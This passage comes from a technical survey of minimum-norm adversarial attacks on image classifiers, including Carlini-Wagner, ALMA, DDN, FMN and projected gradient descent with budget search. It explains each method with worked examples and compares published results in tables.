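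| DDN | 1.46 (99.3%; 1,000) | 0.13 (100%; 100) | 0.17 (99.9%; 1,000) | 1.10 (99.7%; 1,000) |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary | 3.34 (99.98%; 10,000) | 0.11 (100%; 100) | 0.10 (99.3%; 900) | 0.81 (100%; 900) |
| Fast minimum-norm | 1.34 (89.1%; 1,000) | 0.11 (97.3%; 100) | 0.10 (99.3%; 1,000) | 0.82 (99.9%; 1,000) |
| Carlini and Wagner | none (4.6%; 90,000) | 0.12 (100%; 90,000) | 0.21 (100%; 82,667) | 1.17 (99.9%; 52,000) |

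SuperDeepFool's clearest advantage is how little computation it needs. Several attacks come within 0.02 of its medians on the standard networks but need 3 to 27 times as many gradients. In a timing test on the standard CIFAR-10 network, it took 0.48 seconds, compared with 1.42 to 2.33 seconds for the four newer attacks other than Carlini and Wagner's.

On the robust MNIST network, ALMA's median perturbation was 8% shorter than SuperDeepFool's, but ALMA needed about 19 times as much computation. When Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues cut ALMA's run from 1,000 iterations to 100, its median grew fourfold, so it isn't the better choice for a tester with little computing time. The fast minimum-norm attack also had a lower median than SuperDeepFool, although it failed on 11% of the images. On an ordinary MNIST network, all the attacks had similar medians, between 1.34 and 1.37.

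The printed algorithm for SuperDeepFool has no line search, but the appendix describes one at the end of the run. The main CIFAR-10 comparison seems to include this extra step for SuperDeepFool but not for every other attack, since SuperDeepFool's 0.09 matches its appendix figure with a line search, while DDN's 0.13 matches its figure without one. The appendix also allows a comparison on equal terms, with the extra search added to all attacks or to none, though the Fast Adaptive Boundary and fast minimum-norm attacks keep their built-in searches in both cases.

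| Network | SuperDeepFool, no extra search | Best rival, no extra search | SuperDeepFool, with search | Best rival, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 0.10 | 0.10 (ALMA) | 0.09 | 0.10 (ALMA) |
| R1, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.71 (ALMA) | 0.73 | 0.71 (ALMA) |
| R2, adversarially trained | 0.93 | 0.94 (ALMA) | 0.91 | 0.93 (ALMA) |
| R3, adversarially trained | 1.09 | 1.04 (DDN) | 1.04 | 1.04 (DDN) |

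When the attacks are treated equally, SuperDeepFool is one of several with similar strength. Without the line search, it ties with ALMA on the standard network and finds the longest perturbations of the five newer attacks on R3. Speed is therefore a stronger reason to use it than accuracy.

SuperDeepFool is designed for untargeted ℓ2 attacks. Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues also tried an ℓ∞ version, which replaces g/‖g‖² in the projection with sign(g)/‖g‖₁. On two robust CIFAR-10 networks, its median perturbations were 0.019 and 0.027, compared with 0.024 and 0.035 for the fast minimum-norm attack. They also tried a targeted version, which succeeded on 98.2% of images, but they don't explain the failures. They prove separate results for the DeepFool step and the projection, but none for alternating between them.

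### Walking along the boundary

The Brendel-Bethge attack, described in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), starts from an image that the classifier already assigns to another class. In the paper's experiments, this is the nearest such image in the dataset. The attack takes up to ten steps of bisection towards the original image to reach the decision boundary, then follows the boundary towards the original.

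At each point x̃, the attack computes the margin m and its gradient b, and chooses the step δ that solves

minimise ‖x_0 − x̃ − δ‖_p
subject to b·δ = −m, x̃ + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d and ‖δ‖₂² ≤ r

The first condition keeps the new point on the linearised boundary. The paper prints it without the minus sign, which would double the margin instead of cancelling it. The last condition defines a trust region, the neighbourhood in which the attack relies on the linearisation. General-purpose solvers are too slow and numerically unstable for this problem on images, so Brendel and colleagues derived their own solvers for the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

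If the attack on the ellipse example starts from (3, 0.5), bisection finds the boundary at (1.732, 0.5), a distance of 0.732 from the original point. With steps of at most 0.2, the distance falls to 0.595, 0.462, 0.373 and then 0.352, close to the minimum of 0.350. Unlike DeepFool's first step, the attack never uses the gradient at the original image. Brendel and colleagues expect gradients to be most reliable near the boundary, and argue that attacks which travel far from it are more likely to get stuck where gradients are masked.

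They tested the attack on six networks, five of them with defences, and tuned the settings of every rival attack. The gain was largest on an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, where the attack's perturbations had a median ℓ2 length of 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the three medians were 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75. In the ℓ∞ norm, the attack lowered the accuracy of a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 to 37.0% at a budget of 0.0006, while the better of two versions of projected gradient descent lowered it to 50.2%. On the CIFAR-10 network, the difference was only 0.1 points. The attack did worse than a rival in only one test, a targeted ℓ∞ test, by 0.3 points.

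Brendel and colleagues report that the ℓ2 version gets close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack often needs several hundred iterations. The ℓ2 version is also easy to tune. Making the trust region 100 times larger or smaller than the best setting changed its results by less than 15%, while a tenfold error in the learning rate worsened the results of Carlini and Wagner's attack by almost 50%.

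The attack's result depends on where it starts. For the image just above the centre of the wide "cat" ellipse, an attack starting directly below the image would end at the local minimum on the lower edge and never reach the nearer upper edge. In the main experiments, Brendel and colleagues ran each attack five times per image and kept the smallest perturbation. Using one run and one setting instead worsened their attack's results by 15% to 19%, similar to the decline for projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

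## Gradient attacks that weigh size against misclassification

The Fast Adaptive Boundary, SuperDeepFool and Brendel-Bethge attacks use gradients to estimate where the decision boundary lies. Other attacks skip that estimate and run gradient descent on the sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for keeping the original label. The main difficulty is choosing the penalty's weight.

### From a constraint to a penalty

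Gradient descent can reduce a perturbation's size because size changes gradually, but the predicted label stays constant up to the decision boundary and then jumps, so it gives no gradient to follow. Optimisers often handle a constraint by projection: they take a step that ignores the constraint, then move to the nearest allowed point. This suits fixed-budget attacks, because the nearest point within the budget is easy to compute. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that a constraint on the model's prediction allows no such simple projection. Finding the misclassified image nearest to the original is the minimum-norm problem itself.

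Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, describe the fixed-budget problem as having a convex constraint and a non-convex objective, and the minimum-norm problem as the reverse.

A penalty method replaces the label with the margin and moves the constraint into the objective:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0)

The penalty is positive while the image keeps its label and zero beyond the boundary. The weight c sets its importance relative to size. For the two-pixel linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and an input with margin 2, a perturbation of length s straight towards the boundary leaves a margin of 2 − 5s, so the objective is s² + c(2 − 5s). The objective is lowest at s = 2.5c or at the boundary, s = 0.4, whichever comes first. If c is below 0.16, gradient descent settles short of the boundary and the attack fails.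 For any larger c, the lowest point is exactly on the boundary.

For a linear classifier, the smallest sufficient weight is twice the distance to the boundary divided by the length of the margin's gradient, so it differs from image to image. When Rony and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST, the best weights ranged from 2^−11 to 2^5, a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger weights, as one would expect if their boundaries are further away.

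In the linear example, too large a weight does no harm. On a neural network, Carlini and Wagner explain, it makes the first steps greedy, so they reduce the penalty as fast as possible regardless of the perturbation's size. The search can then end at a distant part of the boundary, which is a direction error. On MNIST, their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but produced longer perturbations.

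### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack minimises a sum of this kind for a chosen target class. Its penalty is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, or zero if the target's score is higher. The untargeted version uses the margin, as in the formula above.

They chose this penalty after testing seven candidates, some of which used probabilities instead of raw scores. One measured how far the target's probability was below 0.5. Near the original image, that probability is almost zero and hardly changes, so the attack needs a weight of about a million on average to move at all. Closer to the boundary, the gradient grows exponentially, and the same weight makes the penalty overwhelm the size term. Raw scores change much more evenly along the way.

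With random target classes on MNIST, attacks using the score gap succeeded on every image, and their perturbations had an average length of 3.47. Attacks using cross-entropy, the most common choice in earlier work, also succeeded on every image, but their average length was 4.35. Attacks using the penalty based on a probability of 0.5 succeeded on only 55% of the images.

To keep pixels in range, the attack optimises a new variable w_i for each pixel and sets the pixel's value to

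x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

The function tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1, so the pixel always stays between 0 and 1. Nearly black and nearly white pixels respond slowly to changes in w_i, because a pixel with value p responds at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only 0.02 at p = 0.99.

Carlini and Wagner compared this change of variables with two alternatives. Clipping the pixels after every step can disrupt optimisers that use momentum, because their updates don't account for the clipping. Clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel stuck beyond its limit, where its gradient is zero. With the score-gap penalty, the average perturbation length was 3.47 for the change of variables, 3.41 for clipping after every step, and 4.11 for clipping inside the objective. The change of variables therefore worked, but it was not what made the attack strong.

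### Why a positive κ lengthens the perturbation

The full penalty includes a confidence parameter κ. In the untargeted form it is

max(m(x + δ), −κ)

At κ = 0, the penalty stops falling at the boundary, and the size term pulls back any point beyond it. With a positive κ, the penalty keeps falling until the new class leads by κ. In the linear example, κ = 1 increases the solution's length from 2/5 = 0.4 to 3/5 = 0.6. The extra 0.2 is overshoot, which a line search would remove. On a curved boundary, the nearest point with a lead of κ may also lie in a different direction from the nearest boundary point, so a line search may not recover the minimum.

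The extra length is useful because an adversarial image made for one network often fools another, and a more confident error is more likely to carry over. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one to fool the other. The success rate rose steadily from κ = 0 to κ = 20, where it levelled off near 100%. When they used defensive distillation to train the second network, they needed κ = 40 to reach 100%.

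The right setting for measuring distances is κ = 0, which is the default in the attack's published code (*l2_attack.py*, Carlini 2016). With a positive κ, the program stores only images on which the new class leads by κ, so it discards shorter perturbations that have already changed the label. κ is also measured in units of score, and the scale of the scores varies between networks, so the same κ can lengthen perturbations by very different amounts. On one distilled network, the absolute values of the scores summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 on the undistilled network.

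### Nine searches for one weight

Since the right weight is unknown, the attack searches for it. It starts at c = 0.001 and runs 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable. If no step produces a misclassified image, the attack multiplies c by ten and starts again from the original image. After the first success, it bisects between the largest weight that failed and the smallest that succeeded. In the linear example, the nine runs would go as follows if each reached its lowest point.

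| Search | Weight c | Length where the run settles | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | no |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.025 | no |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | no |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | yes |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.4 | yes |
| 6 | 0.325 | 0.4 | yes |
| 7 | 0.2125 | 0.4 | yes |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.391 | no |
| 9 | 0.184 | 0.4 | yes |

Nine searches of 10,000 steps take 90,000 gradients per image. The 2016 paper describes 20 searches of the same length, although Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps on 92% of runs.

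This bisection varies the balance between perturbation size and misclassification, whereas a line search scales a finished perturbation. Each test repeats the whole optimisation, which may end in a new direction. The bisection can therefore correct direction error, but it doesn't place the result exactly on the boundary.

Each search runs for its full number of steps unless the user turns on an option that stops it when progress stalls. The program keeps the shortest successful perturbation from all nine searches, so a poor final step doesn't affect the result. Some overshoot can remain because the steps have a finite size. Direction error can remain because gradient descent may stop at a local minimum, and because the smallest successful weight doesn't always give the shortest perturbation. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest successful weight gave a perturbation whose length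 was within 5% of that from the best weight in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. They recommend several random starting points to avoid poor local minima, but Carlini's program starts every search at the original image.

In the 2016 comparison, the attack's average ℓ2 lengths were 1.36 on MNIST, 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 2.11, 0.85 and 0.91 for DeepFool. To get their figures, Carlini and Wagner attacked many target classes and kept the closest result, which took vastly more computation than DeepFool. Rony and colleagues later timed the untargeted version with nine searches. It took over 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet images, while DDN, their method of resizing a ball around the original image, took under ten minutes.

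Carlini and Wagner needed different procedures for the other norms. For ℓ0, they run the ℓ2 attack repeatedly until it fails. After each successful run, they restore the pixel that contributes least to the misclassification and bar further changes to it. For ℓ∞, plain gradient descent did badly because the norm penalises only the largest change. If two pixels have changed by almost the same amount, the search alternates between them, reducing one change while the other grows.

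Their remedy is to penalise every change above a threshold τ and to lower τ by 10% after each success. For the easiest target class, the resulting ℓ∞ perturbations averaged 0.13 on MNIST and 0.0092 on CIFAR-10. A simpler attack that takes repeated gradient-sign steps produced larger perturbations on MNIST, averaging 0.14, but smaller ones on CIFAR-10, averaging 0.0078.

### ALMA: adjusting the weight during the run

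The augmented Lagrangian attack, ALMA, avoids the outer search by changing the weight as the perturbation changes. Its starting point is the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with a variable weight called a multiplier:

‖δ‖² + μ · m(x + δ)

While the image keeps its original label, the multiplier μ rises and pushes the image harder towards the boundary. Once the image is misclassified, μ falls and the size term pulls the image back. The right value of μ, 0.16 in the linear example, balances the two forces on the boundary.

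In a simplified version, the attack starts at the original image with μ = 0.1. At each step, it adds 0.02 times the margin to μ, then changes the perturbation's length by −0.1 times the slope of the Lagrangian.

| Step | Multiplier μ | Length | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.140 | 0.070 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.217 | 0.279 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.237 | 0.429 | −0.15 |
| 11 | 0.210 | 0.501 | −0.51 |
| 21 | 0.146 | 0.403 | −0.01 |
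| 22 | 0.146 | 0.395 | 0.03 |

The multiplier has climbed too high by the time the image crosses the boundary, so the perturbation keeps growing until step 11. It then shrinks, and the image crosses back at step 22. The shortest successful perturbation has length 0.403, within 1% of the minimum. A run that stopped at step 11 would have returned 0.429 at best.

The "augmented" part is an extra penalty term that strengthens the push when the constraint is violated, before the multiplier rises. ALMA also averages the multiplier over recent steps to damp the swings, and strengthens the extra term if the attack goes too long without success. It divides the margin by a gap between other scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change the constraint. The same scheme works with other smooth measures of distance, since only the size term changes.

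ALMA runs for a fixed number of steps and returns the closest misclassified image it has visited. Because the search hovers around the decision boundary, it overshoots little, which fits the earlier finding that adding a line search barely shortened its perturbations. A short run is riskier because the multiplier may not have settled. This may be why ALMA did so much worse on the robust MNIST network when it ran for only 100 steps.

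### Primal-dual attacks and the proximal step

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, describe the same adjustment as a game between two players. One player chooses the perturbation r to minimise

λ₁‖r‖ + λ₂ log(1 + e^m)

where m is the margin at x + r. The other player chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which are positive and add up to 1. This player looks only at the label, raising λ₂ while the label is the original one and lowering it after a misclassification. The printed formula for the second player has the condition the wrong way round, but the accompanying explanation gives this rule.

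The player that chooses the perturbation needs the smooth logistic term because the label has no useful gradient. Unlike cross-entropy, this term keeps almost the full gradient of the margin when m is large. The two players optimise different functions, so the game guarantees only a weak form of equilibrium, not the minimal perturbation.

The basic version, PDGD, updates the perturbation by gradient descent on the whole sum. This is awkward for norms with corners, where the gradient jumps. The ℓ1 norm has a corner wherever an entry is zero, and the ℓ∞ norm has one wherever two entries tie for the largest change. PDPGD, the proximal version, uses the gradient only for the logistic term. That step leads to a provisional perturbation v. The attack then picks the u that minimises

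λ‖u‖ + ‖u − v‖₂² / (2t)

where t is the step size and λ = λ₁/λ₂. This proximal step solves the trade-off between a small norm and staying close to v exactly, so it needs no gradient of the norm. For v = (0.30, −0.28, 0.10, 0.02) and tλ = 0.03, it gives these results.

| Norm | What the proximal step does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | moves every entry 0.03 towards zero, stopping at zero | (0.27, −0.25, 0.07, 0) |
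| ℓ2 | shrinks all entries by the same factor | (0.279, −0.260, 0.093, 0.019) |
| ℓ∞ | trims the largest entries to a common level | (0.275, −0.275, 0.10, 0.02) |
| ℓ0 | removes entries below √0.06 ≈ 0.245 | (0.30, −0.28, 0, 0) |

A plain gradient step on the ℓ1 norm would take the last entry from 0.02 to −0.01, and the next would take it back to 0.02, whereas the proximal step leaves it at zero. In ℓ∞, a gradient step would shrink only the first entry and leave the second at −0.28, causing the swings that Carlini and Wagner observed. The proximal step shrinks both.

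In theory, the proximal method's error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T, while the error of plain descent on a norm with corners shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many steps with the proximal method and a hundred times as many with plain descent. These rates are a reason to try the proximal method on neural networks, but they are guaranteed only for convex problems.

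Both attacks run for 500 steps from a random starting perturbation and store the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Matyasko and Chau then refine the best result from all starts for another 500 steps. With 100 starts, this takes about 50,500 gradients per image, more than half as many as Carlini and Wagner's nine searches. Some overshoot can remain because the weights keep shifting and the logistic term still pushes outwards beyond the boundary. Direction error can also remain if every start leads to a poor local minimum.

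Matyasko and Chau's 2021 comparison used three networks for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet. The ℓ2 results on ImageNet show most clearly how well an attack can do from a single start. The table gives average perturbation lengths and the time for 1,000 images.

| Attack | Standard network | Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | Trained against ℓ2 attacks | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.75 | 2.34 | 3.65 | 36,451 |
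| DDN | 0.40 | 2.28 | 3.56 | 3,703 |
| Primal-dual, 1 start | 0.39 | 2.17 | 3.56 | 5,127 |
| Primal-dual, 10 starts | 0.38 | 2.10 | 3.54 | 29,335 |

With a single start, the primal-dual attack found smaller perturbations than Carlini and Wagner's search over weights on all three networks, in about a seventh of the time. DDN was faster still, and its perturbations were nearly as small. Matyasko and Chau had limited Carlini and Wagner's attack to 1,000 steps per search to save time. On the standard network, that attack did worse than DeepFool, whose perturbations averaged 0.54, although it had done better than DeepFool in 2016. Scionis and colleagues warn that different configurations of the same solver may return different solutions, which could explain the reversal.

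Across four norms, the primal-dual attack with its full number of starts found the smallest average perturbation in 35 of 36 comparisons. The largest gains were in ℓ1 and ℓ0. On the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, its average ℓ1 perturbation was 2.32, a third smaller than the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack's 3.48. The gains in ℓ∞ were only 1% to 5%. The ℓ∞ norm also has corners, but the Fast Adaptive Boundary and Brendel-Bethge attacks already handle it without following its gradient, so the proximal step had less to improve.

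The primal-dual attack lost only in ℓ1, on the ImageNet network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, where its perturbations averaged 47.9 and the elastic-net attack's averaged 40.4. The elastic-net attack also uses the proximal step for ℓ1, but it searches for the weight in an outer loop, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does. An adaptive weight therefore usually takes less computation than a searched one, but it doesn't always find a smaller perturbation.

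*Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2023) combines an augmented Lagrangian with proximal steps to attack networks that label every pixel of an image. The attack must satisfy a separate misclassification constraint for each pixel, so searching over a single shared weight would be a poor fit.

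## Gradient attacks that adjust or search over the allowed size

Penalty attacks need a weight whose best value varies greatly from image to image. A limit on the perturbation's size is easier to set, because the attack can check the classifier's label and then lower the limit after a success or raise it after a failure. Some attacks change the limit after every gradient step, while others complete a full run at one limit before trying the next.

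### The Decoupled Direction and Norm attack

DDN, the ℓ2 attack by Rony and colleagues, keeps the perturbation δ on a sphere of radius ε around the original image x. The gradient determines the direction of δ, and the label alone determines the radius. With J for the cross-entropy loss of the original label, each iteration makes three updates:

u = δ + α ∇J(x + δ) / ‖∇J(x + δ)‖₂

ε ← (1 − γ)ε if x + δ is misclassified, otherwise (1 + γ)ε

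δ ← ε u / ‖u‖₂

The attack then clips any pixel outside its range. It returns the shortest perturbation it found that causes misclassification. The radius starts at 1, γ is 0.05, and the step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run. Dividing the gradient by its length matters because the cross-entropy loss can grow by several orders of magnitude on the way to the boundary.

In the ellipse example, the image is at (1, 0.5) and the shortest perturbation has length 0.350. To make the changes easier to see, let the radius start at 0.3, with γ = 0.1 and a constant α of 0.2.

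| Step | Radius ε | Perturbation δ | Margin | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.330 | (0.148, 0.295) | 0.154 | no |
| 2 | 0.363 | (0.148, 0.332) | −0.083 | yes |
| 3 | 0.327 | (0.124, 0.302) | 0.162 | no |
| 4 | 0.359 | (0.130, 0.335) | −0.066 | yes |
| 5 | 0.323 | (0.112, 0.303) | 0.181 | no |

The radius moves back and forth across the boundary while the direction improves. The ratio of δ's first entry to its second falls from 0.50 after step 1 to 0.37 after step 5, compared with 0.33 at the true minimum. Three more steps reduce the length of the shortest successful perturbation to 0.352, within 1% of the minimum.

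The perturbation's direction improves because each gradient step lengthens only the part perpendicular to the boundary, at least where the boundary is flat. Rescaling to the radius then shrinks the parallel part, much as the backward step does in the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack.

A radius that changes by 5% at every step can still settle to within less than 5% of the boundary. One increase followed by one decrease multiplies it by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.9975. Once the direction has settled, each successful perturbation is 0.25% shorter than the last, until an increase no longer reaches the boundary. Closing a 5% gap this way takes about 40 steps. This explains why a line search barely shortened DDN's perturbations in the tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues.

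Rony and colleagues chose γ so that 100 consecutive decreases could take the radius from 1 to about 0.006, roughly the smallest change that an image file can store. Their attack is fast enough to supply examples for training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on them kept 67.6% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 56.1% for a network trained with projected gradient descent. Later attacks lowered the 67.6% only slightly. The lowest accuracy found for that network by 2021 was 66.4%, according to Pintor and colleagues.

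### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends this scheme to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. It follows the gradient of the margin m instead of the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient fades when the network is very confident. It also needs no starting radius. Until it finds a first misclassified point, it sets the radius from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary:

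ε = ‖δ‖_p + m(x + δ) / ‖∇m(x + δ)‖_q

Here q is the exponent of the dual norm. In the ellipse example, the first radius is 0.447 in ℓ2, 0.333 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ1, which match the sizes of DeepFool's first steps. But FMN uses this radius only as a limit on the perturbation's size, and keeps correcting it.

After the first success, the radius grows by a factor of 1 + γ_k when the current point has the original label and shrinks by 1 − γ_k when the point is misclassified. After a misclassification, it also never exceeds the size of the best perturbation so far. The fraction γ_k decays over the K steps of the run along a cosine curve:

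γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ_0 − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

Pintor and colleagues start the step size for adjusting the radius at 0.05 or 0.3 and end at 0.0001, so the last adjustments change the radius by only about 0.01%. The gradient step size decays in the same way.

If a gradient step carries the perturbation outside the radius, the attack projects it back. The projection depends on the norm. For the perturbation (0.30, −0.28, 0.10, 0.02), it works as follows.

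| Norm | Radius | What the projection does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.3 | shrinks all entries by the same factor | (0.213, −0.199, 0.071, 0.014) |
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 | cuts every larger entry to the radius | (0.20, −0.20, 0.10, 0.02) |
| ℓ1 | 0.5 | moves every entry 0.06 towards zero, stopping at zero | (0.24, −0.22, 0.04, 0) |
| ℓ0 | 2 | keeps the two largest entries | (0.30, −0.28, 0, 0) |

FMN leaves a perturbation alone if it is already inside the radius, whereas DDN stretches it to the full radius. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant stretching would keep sparse-norm attacks from exploring nearby points. They tested FMN on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, searching for good settings for each of the other attacks. FMN matched the best attacks in ℓ2 and usually found perturbations at least as small as the other attacks did in the other norms, with less computation.

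### Tuning the loss and the optimiser

The original FMN always uses the same loss, plain gradient descent and the same decay. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2025) makes these parts interchangeable and selects them automatically for each network. Its 12 configurations pair each of three losses with either gradient descent under one of two step-size schedules or one of two versions of the optimiser Adam.

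For each configuration, the program runs 32 trials of Bayesian optimisation to look for the settings with the smallest median perturbation. It spreads the first eight trials over the possible settings. After that, a statistical model predicts the median for untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction, and the program uses both to choose the next trial. On a batch of 128 images, the 32 trials took 263 seconds, or about 53 minutes for all 12 configurations. The tuning has to be repeated for each new network.

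Mura and colleagues tested the result in the ℓ∞ norm on 12 adversarially trained networks, using 1,000 images held out from tuning. The budget was 8/255 for the nine CIFAR-10 networks and 4/255 for the three ImageNet networks. The configuration that did best in tuning lowered every network's measured accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with the original FMN, so the original settings had overstated the robustness of all 12.

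Mura and colleagues also compared tuned FMN with APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, and report that FMN was stronger on 10 of the 12 networks. For CIFAR-10, however, that count uses whichever of three tuned configurations did best on the test images. With only the configuration that tuning ranked first, FMN beat the better of two APGD versions on seven networks, tied on one and lost on four. Most of the differences were below one percentage point, or ten images.

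The most successful loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant then leaves the loss unchanged, so one step size suits more networks. With plain gradient descent and cosine decay, this loss came first on six of the nine CIFAR-10 networks. That configuration differs from the original FMN only in its loss and tuned settings, so the improvement did not require a more sophisticated optimiser.

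### σ-zero and the pixel count

The ℓ0 count is harder to minimise because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes and then stays flat, so its gradient gives no guidance. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function:

Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and a change of 0.003 as 0.01. The function is steepest for changes of about 0.02 and almost flat for large ones, so gradient descent pushes small changes towards zero and has little effect on large ones.

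The attack adds this smooth count, divided by the number of values in the image, to a loss, with no weight to tune between the two. The loss equals the margin plus 1 while the image keeps its original label, and zero once it is misclassified. Gradient descent therefore mainly lowers the margin until the image is misclassified. After that, only the smooth count remains, and the attack removes changes until the original label returns.

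Gradient descent makes many changes tiny but not exactly zero, and each still adds 1 to the true count. After every step, σ-zero therefore sets to zero all changes smaller in magnitude than a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 0.3, then rises when the image is misclassified and falls otherwise, in steps that shrink during the run. With τ = 0.3, the perturbation (0.62, −0.35, 0.28, 0.04) becomes (0.62, −0.35, 0, 0). If this restores the original label, the threshold falls and the next gradient steps can strengthen the remaining changes or add others, which is not possible when pixels are simply removed from a finished perturbation.

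FMN sets the number of changed values directly in ℓ0, while σ-zero sets the smallest change worth keeping, which then determines that number. The σ-zero paper compares the attack with 11 others on 18 MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, using the same settings throughout. Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero changed fewer values, counting each colour value separately, and succeeded more often than the other attacks.

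### Concentrated changes in the ℓ1 norm

Attacks in the ℓ1 norm also tend to make a few large changes. For a linear classifier, the shortest ℓ1 perturbation changes only the pixel that affects the output most. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) tested whether attacks on neural networks need this concentration. It kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single value. After every step, the attacks projected the perturbation onto the set that satisfies the budget, the cap and the pixel range together.

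Shirian and colleagues tested three attacks, including FMN and APGD, on ordinary networks, in 18 combinations of attack and network. For each combination, they looked for the tightest cap on the change to any one value that let the attack keep at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in every combination. At the chosen caps, the median combination kept 97% of its success while the largest change fell by 80%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, APGD succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255.

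Large changes are therefore rarely necessary on ordinary networks at these budgets. The study does not show that the minimal ℓ1 size stays the same under a cap, because most of its attacks ran at a fixed budget that may have been larger than they needed. Results varied more among adversarially trained networks. On two networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, APGD kept less than 95% of its success under every cap.

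Without a cap, APGD can miss perturbations that it would find with one. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, it succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, even though every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap. In a similar case on the ResNet-50, running the attack five times instead of once cut the capped version's lead from 4 to 2 percentage points.

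Shirian and colleagues also tried clipping perturbations to the cap after the attack instead of enforcing the cap during it. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, this reduced APGD's success rate from 92.2% to 46.7% and FMN's from 91.9% to 3.8%. Clipping probably affects FMN more because its perturbations end almost exactly on the decision boundary, so removing even a small useful part restores the original label. APGD's perturbations use the whole budget and often go past the boundary, so they can lose a small part and still change the label.

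### Projected gradient descent and budget search

Projected gradient descent keeps the budget ε fixed for the whole run. It starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget and repeats two operations: a step that raises the loss, and a projection back into the allowed region. In the ℓ∞ norm, the update is

δ ← clip(δ + α sign(∇J(x + δ)), −ε, ε)

followed by clipping to the pixel range. The ℓ2 version divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and shrinks the perturbation if it is longer than ε. With a single step of size ε from the original image, the ℓ∞ version is the fast gradient sign method. Because the attack keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, it tends to use the entire budget.

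A budget search turns this into a minimum-norm attack. It runs the attack at a small budget and doubles the budget until a run succeeds, or, if the first run succeeds, halves it until one fails. The smallest distance then lies between a budget that failed and one that worked, unless the attack missed an adversarial example within the failed budget. Bisection narrows the interval. In the ellipse example, the true ℓ∞ minimum is 0.272, and a search that starts at 0.1 proceeds like this.

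| Run | Budget | Margin at the end | Interval after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.350 | above 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.600 | above 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −1.200 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.250 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.25 to 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.275 | −0.028 | 0.25 to 0.275 |
| 7 | 0.2625 | 0.081 | 0.2625 to 0.275 |

The search returns 0.275, about 1% above the minimum. A line search also bisects, but it tests multiples of one finished perturbation. Each test in a budget search is a new attack that can end in a new direction, so the search can reduce direction error as well as overshoot. However, each test requires a full run. If a run takes 100 steps, the seven runs above use 1,400 queries, while seven tests in a line search use seven.

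A failed run is also weaker evidence than a failed test along a line, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack fails by bad luck at 0.3, the search discards every smaller budget and returns a result above 0.3. Restarts reduce this risk but multiply the computation again.

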